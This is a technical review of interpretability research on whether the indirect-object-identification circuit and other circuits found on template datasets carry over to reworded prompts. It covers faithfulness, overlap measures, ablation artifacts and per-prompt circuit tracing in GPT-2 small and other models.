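# Whether circuits found on template datasets generalize to paraphrases and natural text

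## Circuits, template datasets and what can happen on new prompts

In research on language models, a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim performs a given task. Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internals produce its outputs. Researchers usually look for a circuit by running the model on a template dataset, which consists of hundreds of sentences built from a few fixed patterns with slots for a name, a place or a number. Ordinary users' prompts, web pages and books don't follow such patterns, so finding a circuit on templates doesn't establish whether the same components perform the task when the wording changes.

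Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the problem in terms of causal inference. Altering a component shows the effect on the prompts tested, but claims about other prompts need further evidence. They examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported. One common pattern was to state a finding from a single set of prompts as if it held generally.

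### Components, edges and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Circuit researchers mostly study transformers, which keep a list of numbers called the residual stream at each token position. In every layer, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block read from the residual stream and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them) and brings over a transformed version of what they hold. An MLP block works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, the model in which much of this research began, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

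Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that any component can affect any later one, because components add their outputs to a shared stream. Each such connection is an edge. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and 80,581 in the larger Pythia-1.4b. For a simple copying task, circuits with roughly 12% of the edges in Pythia-160m and 3% of those in Pythia-1.4b were enough for their purposes.

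Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. The basic technique, activation patching, takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes an intact prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the researcher stores every component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs. The corrupt run uses a similar prompt that lacks the clue to the answer. In the third run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupt run. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, that component carried something the answer depended on. Researchers can also do the reverse, restoring a clean activation in the corrupt run to test whether the component is enough to bring the answer back.

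Ablation removes the information in a component or edge by replacing its value with zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a counterfactual prompt. Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a researcher finds for the same model and task.

Patching every edge separately is slow, so researchers have automated the search. ACDC prunes edges one after another, while edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. With EAP and EAP-IG, researchers average each edge's score over the dataset and keep the highest-ranked edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that averaging treats every prompt as an instance of one computation, and that the procedure returns a single circuit whether or not the prompts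 share one.

### Why researchers use templates

Templates make this much easier. For example, a model should complete the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) uses this prompt to illustrate a fully aligned dataset, in which every prompt has the same number of tokens and the starting year is always in the same position. A researcher can therefore average a head's effect at the starting year over hundreds of prompts. Each prompt also has a matched counterfactual. Changing 1741 to 1701 makes almost any ending valid but leaves the rest of the sentence the same, so any change in the output must come from the year.

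When prompts do not line up position by position, a common workaround is to add up an edge's scores over all positions. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can then cancel out. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges in GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation, using a task about names. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied one ranking method to different subsets of the data.

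The matched counterfactual also affects what the experiment measures. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment isolates how the model picks the right name over a random name, which is only part of how the model produces the right name.

Realistic datasets are "not nearly this templatic", as Haklay and colleagues put it. Sentences vary in length, so the tenth token of one doesn't correspond to the tenth token of another, and a paragraph from a novel doesn't come with a copy that differs in one fact. But the features that make templates convenient also make them a narrow sample of text. If the place name always comes before the second verb, a head that depends on that order will look just as important as a head that would matter in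 any wording.

### The indirect-object task and its circuit

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The prompt mentions John, the subject, twice and Mary, the indirect object, once. They wrote 15 templates. In most of them, two people go or work somewhere and one gives the other an object. In two, the pair argue and one then says something to the other. They filled the templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from hand-made lists of 20 common words. Every filler was one token long so that prompts from the same template would align.

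Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, the names in the completed sentence appear in the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or BABA (John, Mary, John, Mary).

GPT-2 small does this well, giving the indirect object a higher probability than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The logit difference, which is the score for the correct name minus the score for the other one, averaged 3.56. On a prompt with that difference, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the other.

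For ablation, Wang and colleagues built a parallel dataset with three unrelated names in each sentence, which keeps the grammar but leaves no single right answer. Setting an activation to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on its usual average as a constant, so they replaced it with its average over the parallel dataset. They averaged within one template at a time, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Across templates they used a looser alignment, which Haklay and colleagues describe as five shared roles: the indirect object, the subject's first occurrence, the token after it, the subject's second occurrence, and the last token.

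The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They claim it carries out a three-step algorithm: identify the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts and what it attends to | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Token after the first "John", to the first "John" | Copies information about "John" one position along |
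| Duplicate Token | 3 | Second "John", to the first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John", to the token after the first "John" | Supplies the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Last token, to the second "John" | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Last token, to the names | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
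| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Last token, to the names | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Last token, mostly to the names | Takes over when the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is good for the Name Movers but weaker for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They list checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads that they did not have time to make.

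The S-Inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information: which name to avoid and where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from altered sentences. They found that the logit difference was roughly 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The circuit therefore relies more than twice as heavily on position as on identity, which might make it sensitive to changes in sentence layout. However, a longer opening before the names left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the circuit uses the distance between the two mentions of the subject.

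The account is also incomplete. It covers only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them left the model unable to do the task. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 87% of the original logit difference.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. In the form that Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues use, it is

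faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, that is, the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison without the empty baseline: their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, and so kept 87% of it.

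When ablation uses counterfactual prompts, a circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.5 without favouring the right answer. If the counterfactual reverses the roles of Mary and John, the empty circuit, which serves as the baseline, will favour "John" about as strongly as the full model favours "Mary". Its logit difference will be near −3.5, compared with about 3.5 for the full model. A circuit that scores both names equally has a logit difference of 0, so its faithfulness is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5.

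The score can exceed 1 because a full model contains components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, and a circuit that omits some of these can beat the full model. If the circuit in the first example reached 3.8 instead of 2.9, its faithfulness would be 1.1. Scores can be much higher in practice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports ratios of 1.285 and 2.586 for the IOI circuit on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompt variants, which repeat the indirect object's name. The score drops below 0 when a circuit does worse than the empty one.

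Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use the same word for two aims, finding the components that help with a task and finding every component that affects it, and they propose a separate measure for each. A score of 1.3 is a success for the first aim but an error of 0.3 for the second, because the circuit leaves out something the model does. Explaining how a model handles new prompts is closer to the second aim.

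### Jaccard overlap, chance and the ceiling

Researchers usually compare two circuits by counting the elements they share. Jaccard overlap is the number of elements in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, so it runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, their overlap is 60 / 140, or about 0.43, even though each circuit contains 60% of the other's edges. A difference in size also lowers the overlap, so a 50-edge circuit contained entirely in a 200-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.25 with it.

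Two circuits will share some edges by chance. Suppose each contains a fraction p of the model's edges, picked at random. A given edge is in both circuits with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing the first by the second gives p / (2 − p), which is about 0.026 at p = 0.05. In a model with 10,000 edges, each circuit would then contain 500, and on average they would share 25 of the 975 that appear in either.

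Chance is a very low bar, though, since some components matter for almost anything a model does. The more useful comparison is the overlap between circuits found on two random halves of the same dataset. Both halves contain the same task in the same wording, so any disagreement comes from sampling. For instance, when several edges have nearly equal scores, small differences in the data decide which ones are included. We shouldn't expect a circuit found on reworded prompts to agree with the original more closely than the two halves agree with each other. This ceiling is only approximate, because each half has less data than the whole, and circuits found on full datasets may agree somewhat better.

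*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports these reference points for language models that grade text. In one comparison, random circuits overlapped by 0.7–5% of edges, circuits for different grading tasks by 24–49%, and circuits from two halves of the same data by 65–80%. An overlap of 40% would therefore be far above chance but within the range for two different tasks.

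The ceiling also varies with the model, the number of prompts and the unit of counting. On Yelp reviews, with 145 pairs of prompts, the circuits from the two halves overlapped by 77.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and by 22.4% in Gemma-3-12B. The Gemma figure rose to 46.5% with 500 pairs. In Gemma-3-27B, on grammaticality judgements, the halves shared 33.6% of edges but 65.4% of components. An overlap figure therefore means little without the ceiling for the same model, dataset and unit.

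### What can happen on new prompts

Nainani and colleagues describe three ways a model could still give the right answer after a prompt's wording changes. The same components may perform the same functions as before, they may perform different functions, or the model may use other components.

All of these are plausible, and the IOI circuit already contains cases like the last two. Researchers first described induction heads as heads that continue repeated text by raising the score of B after A B … A. In the IOI circuit, they instead supply information about where a name first occurred. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. That was a response to ablation rather than to new wording, but it shows that the model has spare components that can do the same job.

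Overlap alone cannot distinguish the three possibilities, because it counts shared components and edges without regard to what they do. A transfer test gives more information by running the circuit found on one set of prompts on another set and measuring its faithfulness there. Success means that the circuit is sufficient on the new prompts, but the full model may still work differently on them, because the test ablates every alternative route. To find out whether a head still has the same function, researchers have to examine what it attends to and what it writes on the new prompts.

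Four views of what usually happens have some support:

- One circuit is reused. Nainani and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small handles their IOI variants with all the components of the original circuit and some additional edges.
- Each template has its own circuit. Gabriel Franco and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits prompt by prompt and, in Makou and colleagues' summary, found that different templates induce systematically different ones.
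- Different-looking circuits do the same work. Makou and colleagues hold that discovery methods pick from many interchangeable sets of edges, so that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism.
- Parts carry over while their description does not. On this view a head goes on mattering when the prompts change, but the account of what it does, written with the original templates in mind, no longer fits.

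A low overlap between two templates' circuits is consistent with both the second and third views. The transfer test, which runs each circuit on the other template's prompts, can help distinguish them. If both circuits fail, the templates probably rely on different mechanisms. If each works about as well as the circuit found on those prompts, the difference in edges may be mostly an accident of the search.

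## The case that one circuit serves new prompts: variants of the indirect-object task

Nainani and colleagues make the most detailed argument for reuse. They tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts chosen to break the algorithm the circuit is said to carry out. That algorithm only removes repeated names and outputs the one left over, whatever the verbs, objects or word order, so it should work on many sentences outside the 15 templates. But it has no name left to output when both names occur twice.

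### Prompts in which both names repeat

The DoubleIO variant inserts a remark about the indirect object, "Mary was happy", between "When John and Mary went to the store" and the usual "John gave a drink to". Both names now appear twice, so an algorithm that removes duplicated names has none left to output. The TripleIO variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes three mentions of Mary and two of John. If the model suppressed the most frequent name, it would answer "John", but the correct answer is still "Mary" because John is giving the drink.

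Nainani and colleagues ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The model does worse on the variants but still assigns "Mary" a higher logit than the other name. If we compare only the two names, logit differences of 2.118 and 1.227 correspond to probabilities of about 89% and 77% for "Mary". The circuit performs almost as well on the variants as on the original prompts, and slightly better on TripleIO. It also outperforms the full model on the variants, even though it shouldn't be able to solve them.

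Wang and colleagues had already used the same weakness to build adversarial examples, which are prompts designed to make a model fail. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives the gift. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which it ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. As a control, they made the inserted sentence about John instead. The logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the share fell to 0.4%, so the earlier drop came from repeating "Mary" and not from adding a sentence.

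This result partly supports the algorithm, because it led Wang and colleagues to expect the weakness. But a model that removed every repeated name would have no basis for choosing between the two names, and GPT-2 small still chose correctly on more than three-quarters of these prompts. The wording of the insertion probably matters too. DoubleIO prompts repeat the names in the same pattern as the adversarial prompts, yet the model's logit difference was 2.118 on DoubleIO prompts and 1.23 on adversarial ones.

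### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's surprising success to how researchers run it on its own. The IOI circuit consists of heads at particular positions, and it includes its three Duplicate Token heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. Researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages. On a DoubleIO prompt, this includes the output of those three heads at the second "Mary", so the circuit loses the information that Mary has occurred before but keeps it for John. The later heads therefore receive only one duplicate to suppress, which is always the wrong answer.

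They call this S2 Hacking, after S2, their label for the subject's second mention. To follow it through the circuit, they measured the ratio between each head's attention to the token that favours the right answer and its attention to the matching token for the other name. A ratio of 1 means the head attends equally to both. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position within the layer, both counted from zero.

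The effect starts in Duplicate Token head 3.0. In the full model, its ratio is close to 1, meaning that it responds about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit the ratio is well above 1. The same happens in Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, which come next. S-Inhibition head 8.6 then divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". This steers the Name Movers away from "John", and they copy "Mary".

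Induction head 6.9 and S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour John's second mention even in the full model. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the two S-Inhibition heads may explain why the model still gets most DoubleIO prompts right.

S2 Hacking is a problem for transfer tests generally. Before researchers can run this circuit on a new prompt, they have to mark which token is the subject's second mention. The ablation then preserves the signal at that token and removes the competing one, which in effect gives the circuit the name to avoid. A test that measured only the circuit's accuracy would have counted DoubleIO and TripleIO as successes. The mismatch is visible only because the faithfulness score compares the circuit with the model.

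The ablation also weakens one of the arguments for reuse, because it removes most of what is new about the variants. In the isolated circuit, most heads' attention to their usual tokens changed by no more than about 0.05 between the original prompts and the variants. Nainani and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads kept their functions, but we would expect the heads to behave as before once the ablation has removed those differences. In the full model, several heads' attention changed more, especially that of the Name Movers.

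### The circuits found on the variants

To learn how the model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues looked for a new circuit for each. They started from the original circuit and restored paths that the ablation had cut, one input token at a time. On DoubleIO, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621. The circuit did the task less well but matched the model more closely, as its faithfulness went from 1.285 to 0.765, where 1 is an exact match. Restoring the paths from the first "Mary" changed little, and adding paths from other tokens made the match worse.

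On TripleIO they restored the paths from the second and third "Mary", which gave a logit difference of 0.974. They list this circuit's faithfulness as 0.778, although 0.974 / 1.227 is 0.794.

All three circuits have the same 26 heads. The original has 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit has 120 and the TripleIO circuit has 130. Each larger circuit contains all the edges of the smaller ones, so the Jaccard overlap of edges with the original is 110/120 (0.92) for DoubleIO and 110/130 (0.85) for TripleIO.

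If the heads now flag both names as repeats, something else must distinguish them. Nainani and colleagues noticed that both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when Mary is the first name in the prompt, so they looked for heads that respond to name order. The best candidate was head 2.2, one of the two Previous Token heads, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first. They describe this pattern as "first come, first serve". The other Previous Token head, 4.11, attends to both names similarly.

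I wouldn't lean on this part of the account too heavily.

The evidence for head 2.2 consists of attention patterns and single-path effects, and the direction of the effect is puzzling. In the circuit, a Previous Token head that attends to Mary helps mark her as a repeat, which should make the model less likely to choose her. Yet the model does better with the name order in which the head attends to her. Nainani and colleagues leave the full mechanism to future work. An effect of name order is consistent with *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), in which Franco and colleagues found that prompt-by-prompt circuits cluster partly by name order.

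### How much of the overlap the method built in

A search that starts from the original circuit and only adds paths will always return a circuit that contains the original. The search therefore guarantees the 100% overlap of heads and the nesting of the edges, whatever the model does. The edge overlap of 0.92 is also suspiciously high. It exceeds the overlap that Feldhus and colleagues found between two halves of the same data, although they used other models and an automated search. Nainani and colleagues don't report removing heads from the enlarged circuits to test whether the variants need each one.

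Nainani and colleagues' second step was more independent of the original circuit. They repeated path patching, the technique Wang and colleagues had used to find that circuit, on every head in the model, so they could have found heads outside it. Path patching changes a head's output only along chosen paths and holds the other heads fixed, which isolates the head's direct effect on the path's endpoint.

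They worked backwards from the output. The original Name Movers affected the logits as much as before, and no other head had a large enough effect to count as a Name Mover. The original S-Inhibition heads had the largest effects on the Name Movers' queries, which determine what those heads attend to. The heads that fed the S-Inhibition heads from the second "John" were also much the same. From the second "Mary", the same heads had a significant effect in the opposite direction, as expected if they also mark "Mary" as repeated.

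This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the main heads, but it doesn't establish 100% overlap. Eight of the 26 heads are Backup Name Movers, which Wang and colleagues chose for their effects after knocking out the Name Movers. Nainani and colleagues describe no such knockout on the variants. The 100% figure also ignores the positions where heads act. In the variants, the Duplicate Token heads act at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John". Wang and colleagues defined the circuit as heads at particular positions, and counting that way would show less overlap.

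The new circuits also leave more of the model's logit difference unexplained. The DoubleIO circuit misses 23%, compared with about 10% for the original circuit on the original prompts, and other components may supply some of the missing share. The variants are also similar to the original templates, with a clause or two inserted and the ending unchanged. Passive sentences or scenes with three people would be a harder test.

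### The same heads without the same algorithm

The variants support the claim that the model reuses the same heads on new prompts, but contradict the claim that it still uses the same algorithm. On a DoubleIO prompt, the heads detect that "Mary" is repeated, yet the model usually outputs "Mary", so it can't be following the rule "remove any name that occurs twice".

A natural revision is that the heads flag every repeated name, and the S-Inhibition heads compare the flags and usually act on John's. This doesn't explain why John's flag usually has the stronger effect. In all of these prompts, John is both the last person mentioned and the subject of the final verb. Even the crude rule "avoid the most recent name" would give the right answer on every original, DoubleIO and TripleIO prompt. That rule can't be the full explanation, since a second "Mary" would then do no harm, but results on these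 prompts can't show whether recency or grammar makes the difference. To separate the two, researchers would need prompts in which the giver isn't the last person named.

A small test from 2026 suggests that the role of the repeated name also matters. It used 128 matched pairs of prompts in which John and Mary visit either "Mary Park" or a park with a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". The second "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average (standard deviation 0.84 across pairs), compared with drops of 1.37 on DoubleIO and 2.32 on Wang and colleagues' adversarial prompts. The model preferred the right name on 94.5% of prompts with the second "Mary", down from 95.4% with the neutral name.

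The Duplicate Token heads responded to the "Mary" in the park's name about as strongly as to a repeated subject. Their attention from that "Mary" to the first one averaged 0.53–0.57, and was almost zero in the control prompts. The S-Inhibition heads, however, mostly continued to attend to the second "John", so detecting a repeated name isn't enough to suppress it. The test can't show why the S-Inhibition heads ignore the "Mary" in the park's name, because it involved no ablation or patching.

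### New words, names and sentence frames

DoubleIO and TripleIO change how often the names occur and leave most of the other wording alone. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, kept the original pattern of names and changed the wording in three tests. The first replaced the seven places and seven objects with new ones, such as "museum" and "coin". The second used eight new names. The third changed the sentence frame, so that two people "arrived at" a place and "it was John who handed a drink to" Mary.

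For each prompt, Munigety made a partner with a different pair of names in the same order. Munigety then patched one head's output from the original prompt into the run on its partner to measure how much of the lost logit difference that head can restore at the last token. A value of 1 means the head restores all of it, and a negative value means the head shifts the logit difference away from the right answer.

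| | Original prompts | New places and objects | New sentence frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover 9.9 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Name Mover 9.6 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Name Mover 10.0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Negative Name Mover 10.7 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.54 |
| Model's logit difference | 3.73 | 3.47 | 3.22 |

The values barely change. With the eight new names, the model's logit difference was 3.83 and it made no errors. Munigety concludes that the circuit transfers cleanly, but the figures cover only four heads, all at the output end. Because the two prompts in each pair differ only in their names, the experiment tests whether these heads still copy a name. The Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition heads, which determine which name to copy, could have changed without affecting these numbers much.

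Units smaller than heads transferred less well. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only some of which are active at once, on layer 9 at the last token. Each of the 16 original names had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the subject. In the new sentence frame, the ten most selective features remained active at nearly their old strength. But removing one lowered the logit difference by only 0.42 on average on prompts where its name was the right answer, compared with 0.89 on the original prompts. With the new names, three other features dominated, and none of these ten was the most active.

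All of these tests use GPT-2 small. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and found that each routes the IOI task through small subspaces of its activations at two sites, which suggests that the models share some structure. But different sets of heads could write to the same subspace, so this finding doesn't show that any particular head is reused.

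### Where the object matters

The algorithm does not use the place or the object, but both affect how closely the circuit matches the model, even on ordinary IOI prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when the circuit and the model give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge.

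The researchers ablated everything outside the circuit by substituting activations from a second prompt. Their main experiment combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, for a million pairs. The circuit's output diverged from the full model's by 5.15 on average and 14.64 at most. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, the replacement prompt could mention a different place and object, so the activations outside the circuit often came from a different scene. In several of the worst cases, the circuit's top prediction was "them".

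A second experiment kept the place and object the same. The average divergence fell to 0.59, so the circuit usually comes much closer to the model than the first experiment implies. But the maximum was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list ten of the worst cases, and in all ten the model predicts the right person while the circuit predicts the subject. The dataset has only eight objects, and the object is a kiss in four of these cases, a necklace in three, a basketball in two and a ring in one. All ten also come from the template in which the pair "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so romance may be only part of the explanation.

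*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied the model's errors and found a mechanism by which the object can matter. GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. With mean ablation, the original circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the remaining errors the circuit gave the right answer, so here too it outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. The figures depend on the type of ablation. When Zhang and colleagues used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, agreement rose to 40.6% on errors and fell to 91.2% on correct answers.

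They then searched for heads omitted from the circuit that would make it reproduce the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, adding 63 head-position pairs raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In one kind of error, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney".

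For each of these 137 prompts, they replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they also held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through heads that were already in the circuit. Giving the original circuit's Name Movers only the altered signal from the S-Inhibition heads was enough to produce the wrong name on 120 of the 137.

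A second route begins in five first-layer heads, including Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 0.10. Zhang and colleagues found that, besides marking the subject's second mention, those two heads write at the indirect object's position, where they help change how the Name Movers attend to that name. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

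## The case that each template has its own circuit

If each template has its own circuit, rewording a dataset should change the circuit that a search returns. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this change in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They ran EAP-IG on paraphrased prompts for IOI and greater-than (completing a span of years with a later year) and compared the resulting circuits pair by pair. For IOI, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.89 in GPT-2 small, 0.88 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.74 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. For greater-than, it was 0.64 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.85 in the instruction-tuned version.

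Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call this effect rephrasing variance. They cite Méloux and colleagues as finding that paraphrases can yield "dramatically different circuits", but the measured differences are smaller than that phrase suggests. In the same five combinations of model and task, the overlap averaged 0.80 between paraphrased datasets and 0.43 between random resamples of a single dataset, so rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did.

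However, each of these circuits is an average over a whole dataset, which can hide differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. A better test is to find a circuit for each prompt and check whether prompts from the same template have similar circuits.

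### Tracing one prompt at a time

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues find circuits for individual prompts using ACC++, a method that requires no counterfactual prompts or patching. ACC++ explains why each attention head attends where it does, using the directions that the head reads from the residual stream.

To decide how much the token at position d should attend to the token at position s, a head computes a score from the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, x_d and x_s, and a matrix Ω that training has fixed. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k, so that

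score = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

The score is high when x_d has a large component along some u_k and x_s has a large component along the matching v_k. Each pair of directions therefore works like a channel through which earlier parts of the model can influence the head's attention. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

For the prompt about Mary and John, the tracing goes roughly as follows:

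1. Start with a head that directly affects the score of "Mary", such as Name Mover 9.9, which attends from the final "to" to "Mary".
2. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components, and measure how much of each output lies along each of the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention to "Mary". Remove candidates, largest first, until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals. Repeat the procedure for the tokens that the head could attend to.
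4. Do the same for every head that sent a signal, and continue back through the model until no heads remain.

On IOI prompts, the resulting circuits have about 154 edges in GPT-2 small, 147 in Pythia-160M and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. They are incomplete because ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal. It also leaves out components that only change what a head copies from the positions it attends to, because the method explains where heads attend.

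### Clusters among 3,000 prompts

Franco and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each combination of 15 templates and two name orders, or 3,000 in all, and traced those that each model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edge–direction pairs, so two circuits that use the same edge along different directions count as different. They then computed the Jaccard overlap between each pair of circuits and grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging the most similar groups.

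In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order (ABBA or BABA), with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the two name orders tended to separate, but several clusters mixed name orders and wordings, so the circuits probably depend on finer details of the prompt.

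Only Pythia-160M fits the claim that each template has its own circuit, at least if "template" means a particular wording. In GPT-2 small, all 15 wordings fall into the same two clusters.

Circuits in different clusters may also differ only slightly. For each cluster, Franco and colleagues chose as its representative the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. They compared two representatives in Pythia-160M, one for a template in which the pair "were working at" a place and one for a template in which they "were commuting to" it. The two circuits were highly similar. One difference was that head 4.5 also acted on the second "to" in the commuting prompt. The working prompt has only one "to", so this may be a small adjustment for an extra word rather than a new way of doing the task.

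The templates also separated more sharply when the researchers compared edges instead of components, and more sharply still when they compared edge–direction pairs. Across templates, the heads involved are therefore more similar than the signals that pass between them. This is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small reuses the main IOI heads on new variants.

### One head with different inputs

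Name Mover 9.9 is the clearest example of a head that does the same job in both circuits but receives different signals. It appears in the representative circuits for both name orders and copies the indirect object in both. Franco and colleagues added up the signals that reach it at the final "to" in each circuit and measured the cosine similarity between the two totals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was negative at "to" and close to zero at the name the head attends to. Induction head 5.9, by contrast, received almost the same signals in both circuits.

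To find out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues collected passages in which each one was strong and had a language model write a short description. In the BABA representative ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"), four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features match. In the ABBA representative, the indirect object comes first, so this feature can't identify it. The signals there have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

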